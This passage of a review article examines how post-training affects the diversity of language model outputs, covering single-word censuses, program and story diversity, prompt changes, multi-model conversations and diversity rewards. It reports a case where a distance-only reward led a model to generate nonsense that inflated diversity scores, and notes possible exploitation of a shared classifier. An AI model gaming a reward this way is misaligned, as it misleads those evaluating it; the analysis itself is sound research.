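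The experiments are weaker evidence about the effect of alignment than the five pairs suggest. Llama 2 and its chat version were the only base and aligned pair, but Murthy and colleagues left the base model out of both experiments because it gave too many invalid answers. They also left Tulu's non-aligned model out of the colour experiment. The remaining pairs mostly compare SFT with preference tuning, and one non-aligned model, Openchat, had already been trained with reinforcement learning. A prompt that describes a person's age, job and home state may be a poor way to simulate an individual. The number of concepts depends on the assumptions of the process, and the researchers used a version that favours fewer groups.

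### Exact matches between single words

The simplest way to avoid embeddings is to ask for single words, as Parikh did in his census. The October 2026 version has 96 prompts and covers 105 models, most of which gave eight answers per prompt. It merges plurals and spelling variants, but otherwise counts two answers as a match only if they are the same word.

In 28 of the 96 categories, one word accounted for at least 80% of the answers. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, "hammer" 95% for tools and "rose" 92% for flowers. When the prompt asked for any word at all, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

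Parikh compared the models' answers in 20 categories with first answers from American undergraduates, collected around 2004. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of models' answers and 36% of people's, and models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the categories. For a fairer comparison, he also counted only each model's most frequent answer in the 14 categories with complete human data. The most common answer then made up 75% of models' answers and 34% of people's, and the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

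For the three model families with public intermediate versions, Parikh also reports the average entropy of 20 answers per prompt after each stage. The table shows this entropy converted to an effective number of answers.

| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 15.1 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |

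Most of the change on this measure also came from SFT. Preference tuning further narrowed the answers of the two Olmo models and barely changed Tülu's. Because base models often fail to give a proper answer, Parikh also compared the probabilities the models assigned to the most common answers in the census. The base models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, and SFT did not increase that share.

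Differences in style and length don't affect the census, because its answers are single words, but its results may not extend to stories or arguments. Small changes to the prompt can also change the results. "Diamond" made up 30% of answers to a request for a gemstone and 88% of answers to a request for a precious stone. Without the one-word instruction, "oak" was still the most common tree, at 95% of answers, but the ranking of models by how unusual their answers were correlated at only 0.58 with the original ranking. The human comparison is also limited, because the students were listing as many examples as they could and came from one country. Two thirds of them named the United States when asked for a country, an answer that models almost never gave.

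### Variety among good answers

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) measured quality and diversity together in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, because varied answers are of little help if they are useless. They found that preference-tuned models produced more useful variety than SFT or base models, which challenges the general claim that preference tuning reduces diversity.

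The main experiment used 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each prompt described the input to a program but not what the program should do with it. The models wrote 32 programs per task, and the researchers ran every program on the same test inputs. A program counted as valid if it always produced an output without an error, and two valid programs counted as equivalent if their outputs were identical. This method uses neither embeddings nor human judgment, but the test inputs can miss rare cases where two programs differ.

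Preference-tuned models were 1.86 standard deviations less varied than SFT models when measured by embedding distance, but 0.77 standard deviations more varied on the measure that included validity. The advantage on the second measure came mainly from reinforcement learning, since DPO alone did not differ significantly from SFT.

The gain came from a higher proportion of valid programs. Among valid programs, the preference-tuned models generally produced more duplicates than the SFT models, but they wrote so many more valid programs that the total number of different ones could still rise.

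The scoring rule for programs may exaggerate this benefit. A pair scores 0 if both programs fail or if both are valid and equivalent, and 1 otherwise, so a valid program paired with a failed one counts as diverse. Suppose two models can each write only one working program. If the first succeeds 10% of the time and the second 50%, about 18% of the first model's pairs score 1, compared with about half of the second's. The second model appears more diverse only because it succeeds more often.

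The researchers also tested 100 creative writing prompts, with a different scoring rule. GPT-4.1 mini rated the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair on scales from 0 to 1, and a pair's score was

quality of story 1 × quality of story 2 × (1 − similarity)

Two stories with a quality of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.4 have a diversity score of 0.15. If the quality rises to 0.8 and the similarity to 0.6, the score rises to 0.26, so better stories can count as more diverse even when they are more alike.

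Preference-tuned models scored 1.54 standard deviations higher than SFT models when quality counted toward the score, but 2.39 lower when the judge rated similarity alone. The second result is further evidence of narrowing that doesn't depend on embeddings, though it does depend on how one language model rates the similarity of stories.

The effect of preference tuning on useful variety therefore depends on how many of the model's answers were already good before tuning. If a model already writes acceptable stories most of the time, better quality can do little to make up for greater similarity. Quality can improve much more in a base model that rarely produces a valid program. This difference may explain why larger models scored higher on quality-weighted diversity here but were often less varied in NoveltyBench.

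## What happens when the measured diversity is pushed up

If embedding distance measures the variety of ideas, a change that increases the distance should also bring new ideas. Researchers have tried to raise diversity scores with new prompts, higher temperatures and rewards during training. Some of these changes raised a score without a clear gain in ideas, and one raised it by producing nonsense, so the results are evidence about the measures as well as the methods.

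### Prompts that ask for startling metaphors

Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers would have to change how they train models, because answers stayed similar even with min-p sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampler is no evidence that other changes that don't require training would fail. They also cite their own reanalysis of human ratings collected by the developers of min-p, in which min-p showed no advantage in diversity over ordinary sampling.

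They then tried five new versions of the prompt. The first asked for a "creative" metaphor, the second for an original one without clichés, and the third for one inspired by an unexpected domain. The fourth told the model to consider what most models would write and do something else. The fifth, which had the largest effect, told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The table compares the poet prompt with the original, averaged over the twelve topics.

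| Measure | Original prompt | Poet prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, all models pooled | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Participation ratio, all models pooled | 13.8 | 44.8 |
| Rao's *Q*, all models pooled | 0.341 | 0.443 |
| Effective rank within a model | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Share of the most common idea, among classified answers | 48% | 34% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 |

The size of the gain depends on the measure. Effective rank nearly tripled, while Rao's *Q* rose by 30%. Effective rank rose more because it counts the directions in which answers differ, however small the differences. The poet prompt widened the angles between the models' average answers for only one of the twelve topics.

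For the last two rows, Claude Fable 5 labelled the core idea of 100 answers for each topic and prompt. The most common idea made up a clearly smaller share of the answers, but the rise in the effective number of ideas was not statistically significant (the smallest *p*-value in any of the idea-count tests was 0.39). With twelve topics, the sign test gives that value when eight topics move one way and four the other, and the value falls below 0.05 only if the split is at least 10–2, so the test could easily miss a moderate increase.

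The count also ignores rare ideas, because Schaeffer and colleagues kept only those with at least 10 answers. The share of answers that fitted none of these ideas rose from 20% with the original prompt to between 39% and 45% with the two new prompts they labelled. If each of these answers contained a different new idea, the effective number of ideas across all 100 answers would rise from about 8 to about 20. If they were odd variations on familiar ideas, it would hardly change. The labels don't show which happened, so the poet prompt may have produced new ideas. The experiment does show that effective rank can rise steeply without a detectable rise in common ideas. The researchers did not assess the quality of the metaphors.

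### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) change the request more radically in *Verbalized Sampling*. They ask a model to write several answers in one response, such as five jokes about coffee, and to state a probability for each. They argue that human raters favour familiar text, so preference tuning pushes a model towards its most typical answer. A request for a distribution has no single typical answer, and a good response has to contain some variety. They claim that the method makes creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as it is with direct prompting.

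Some of that gain may come from asking for a list. When a model writes five jokes in one response, the first four are in its context as it writes the fifth, so it can avoid repeating them, whereas separate runs have no access to each other's jokes. This is fine for a user who wants five different jokes, but it means the method changes the task as well as the answers. The model also generates the stated probabilities as text, so they may not match how often it would give each joke.

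### Conversations between models

The largest set of interventions concerns conversations rather than answers to a single prompt. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk to each other without a topic, task or reward. The researchers ran three 1,000-round conversations with each of five models and embedded each ten-round block as one vector. The average cosine distance between the first ten rounds and the last 500 was only 0.192, even though the models kept using new words.

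Conversations between people moved further from their starting point than conversations between models. The researchers compared human discussions of six Reddit questions with model conversations that started from the same questions and ran for the same number of tokens. The average distance from the start was 0.507 for people and 0.367 for models. The human conversations had more participants, but adjusting for this reduced the gap only from 0.140 to 0.126.

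To see how the conversations were organised, Kong and colleagues pooled each model's 300 blocks and grouped them with spherical k-means, a version of k-means for vectors scaled to length 1. They tried 2 to 10 clusters, with 30 random starts for each number. After excluding solutions with very small clusters and checking that the results were stable, they chose the smallest number of clusters whose silhouette score was within 0.005 of the best.

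The clusters corresponded more closely to separate conversations than to early and late stages. For Phi-4, both clusters appeared in all three conversations, one covering requests to clarify a task and the other covering feedback and learning. The method always returns more than one cluster, so finding several means little. The distance between the cluster centres is more informative. It averaged only 0.162, which suggests that the clusters were neighbouring regions rather than widely separated topics.

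None of the 13 kinds of intervention reliably restored coherent variety. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 made Phi-4's vocabulary about 36 times as large, but the average distance from the start of a conversation fell from 0.15 to 0.02, and the distance between separate conversations fell from 0.45 to 0.02. At temperature 2, the text broke down into unrelated words and fragments of code. The distances probably fell because a block of ten rounds contains so many random words that their effects average out, which makes the blocks look much alike.

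The narrowing also occurred in two "uncensored" models, which other developers had fine-tuned to refuse fewer requests. Kong and colleagues therefore suspect that the narrowing comes from models repeatedly continuing their own text, not from safety training. But neither uncensored model is a base model, so other kinds of tuning could still contribute.

### A reward for distance alone

One of the interventions trained Qwen-7B to move away from what the conversation had already covered. At each turn the model wrote six candidate replies, and each received the reward

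r = 0.7 log(1 − s₁) + 0.3 log(1 − s₂)

Here *s₁* is the reply's similarity to the previous two rounds and to the other speakers' current replies, and *s₂* is its similarity to the first three rounds. A tiny added constant prevents the logarithm of zero. If both similarities are 0.5, the reward is −0.69, and if both are 0.99, it is −4.6, so near-repetition is penalized heavily. The reward doesn't depend on whether a reply makes sense, and only a KL penalty held the model near its starting point.

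Training raised the average distance from the start of a conversation by 0.403 and the distance between conversations by 0.259. Both increases were statistically significant, but most of the 0.403 came from an early jump. When Kong and colleagues measured from the second block instead of the first, that increase was 0.094 and no longer significant.

The transcripts show that the distance between conversations increased because each had settled on different nonsense. In one, the model repeated "next step" in English and Chinese, mixed with brand names and pieces of code. In another, it kept returning to broken phrases about mathematics.

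A word count revealed the failure, because the trained model's vocabulary stopped growing early while the untrained model's kept growing. A temperature of 2 produced the reverse pattern, with a huge vocabulary and almost no embedding distance. Nonsense can therefore raise or lower either measure, depending on whether the words are random or repeated.

The embeddings had passed a validation test in which two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rated how similar 200 pairs of blocks were in meaning. Their ratings had rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.72 with embedding distance. But all of those blocks came from conversations without any intervention, and embedding distance may not track meaning as well in text from a model trained to increase it.

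### A learned judgment of difference

Other methods reward difference only when the answer is also good. Darling, introduced by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, uses a classifier instead of embedding distance. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, and the classifier decides which of them are equivalent. Each answer then receives

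reward = quality score × share of the other answers that differ from it

Suppose two of four jokes about programming rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so its quality score is multiplied by 2/3. The other two jokes keep their full scores. A worthless answer gains nothing by being different, because its quality score is near zero.

The researchers trained two Llama models on 10,000 real user prompts and compared Darling with GRPO, which rewarded quality alone. AlpacaEval gives the percentage of comparisons a model's answers win, as judged by GPT-4o and adjusted for length. EQ-Bench is a creative writing test judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

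| Model | Distinct answers, NoveltyBench | Distinct four-word sequences | AlpacaEval | EQ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B before training | 5.28 | 93.9% | 31.9% | 636 |
| With GRPO | 2.08 | 92.8% | 48.7% | 659 |
| With Darling | 5.49 | 96.0% | 55.2% | 905 |
| Llama 70B before training | 2.95 | 91.7% | 44.6% | 737 |
| With GRPO | 2.31 | 94.6% | 73.3% | 1261 |
| With Darling | 4.26 | 95.3% | 80.4% | 1531 |

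Darling mainly prevented the loss of diversity that GRPO caused in the smaller model, and it raised the larger model's number of distinct answers well above the starting level. Both models also gave higher-quality answers than with GRPO, which the researchers attribute to broader exploration during training. This is good evidence that reward training need not narrow a model's answers if the reward includes diversity.

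The NoveltyBench figures are not a fully independent test of Darling. Li and colleagues trained Darling's classifier on the same human judgments as the benchmark's own classifier, so a model that learned to exploit mistakes in one could also get inflated scores from the other. The EQ-Bench results don't have this problem. Among models of similar overall strength, the smaller Darling model scored highest for originality and avoiding clichés.

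Distinct word sequences are a poor substitute for either. GRPO reduced the larger model's distinct answers from 2.95 to 2.31, yet its share of distinct word sequences rose. Judging by word sequences alone, GRPO would seem to have made the answers more varied.

One published example shows that measured diversity depends on what counts as a different answer. The prompt asked for one online shop that sells leather wallets and said no reasoning was needed. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. After Darling training, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and then Bellroy again, each with a long justification. The researchers count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ, but a user who wanted only the name of a shop would count three different answers.

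### Separate modes within one model

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) returns to embedding distance but adds safeguards. Its method, MoDA, puts a short instruction such as "You are role 3" before the user's prompt. During training, the model answers each prompt under six role numbers, and each answer is rewarded for its distance from the nearest of the other five. The roles have no assigned personalities, so the model has to learn how they should differ.

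Using the distance to the nearest answer means that identical answers get no credit for diversity. If five answers were identical and the sixth was very different, an average distance would still give the five copies some credit, but each copy's distance to its nearest answer would be zero.

An answer also has to pass a quality test before it earns diversity credit. A frozen copy of the starting model writes five answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them to set that prompt's threshold. Further penalties apply to excessive length, switching languages and mentioning the role number. These rules are meant to prevent the kind of failure that Kong and colleagues saw, where the reward had no quality term.

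Training Qwen3-8B raised its Sentence-BERT diversity score by 265% on prompts held out from Jiang's collection. Across four open-ended benchmarks, the same score rose by 155.5% and a version of the Vendi Score rose by 94.0%. The model did not lose general ability, as its average accuracy on seven general benchmarks, including school mathematics and factual questions, rose by 10.3 percentage points. However, those benchmarks are weak evidence of whether its stories or metaphors were good.

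The embedding gains are partly circular because the reward and the diversity measure both use a Sentence-BERT encoder. A count of colour names provides a check. In 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue", MoDA gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the starting model. Both measures show an increase in diversity, which is stronger evidence than either alone. Some of the gain may come from the role numbers in the prompt, since the rewording experiment showed that changing the prompt alone can greatly increase measured diversity.

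*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* attributes the collapse to narrow examples and changes the training data instead of the reward. Such a method doesn't have to reward a diversity score, so training is less likely to teach the model to exploit one.

Measures of diversity can conflict even when the text is coherent. With the forward penalty, GX-Chen and colleagues' method, MARA, produced more distinct ideas while the embedding distance fell, so a researcher who looked only at the embeddings would have rejected a method that may have worked.

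### More varied than the target

A model's answers can also be too varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* uses the term over-dispersion for answers more varied than those of the population the model is meant to represent. The collision gap, which is positive for a collapsed model, is then negative because two model answers match less often than two answers from the population.

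Suppose 50% of people compare time to a river, 30% to a thief and 20% to a weaver. The chance that two people give the same answer is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 0.38. The table compares these people with two models, one that produces the river 90% of the time and the thief 10%, and another that produces 20 images equally often.

| Source of answers | Chance of a match | Collision gap | Effective number |
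|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.38 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Repetitive model | 0.82 | +0.44 | 1.4 |
| Over-dispersed model | 0.05 | −0.33 | 20 |

The third row has by far the highest effective number, but that model represents people badly because it gives the river in only 5% of its answers instead of 50%. A gap of zero does not prove a good match either. A model that compared time to a candle, a train and a book in shares of 50%, 30% and 20% would have no gap, but it would also have no answers in common with the people.

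The right amount of variety therefore depends on the purpose. Someone who wants ideas for a poem may prefer the model with 20 images, while someone simulating a survey needs the answers to match the human proportions. For questions with one right answer, such as Einstein's birthday, *Forty Shades of Blue* lets the user leave out the role number and get the model's standard behaviour.

A diversity reward doesn't specify how much diversity is enough. In the conversation study, training with such a reward increased the distance from the start by 0.403, nearly three times the gap of 0.140 between people and models on Reddit, though the two figures come from blocks of different lengths. By that measure alone, the nonsense could have seemed more varied than human writing. Supervised fine-tuning on human answers uses those answers as a target, so it can correct both too little diversity and too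 much.

Schaeffer and colleagues have no human metaphors written in response to the poet prompt, so an effective rank of 120.2 could be too low, too high or about right.
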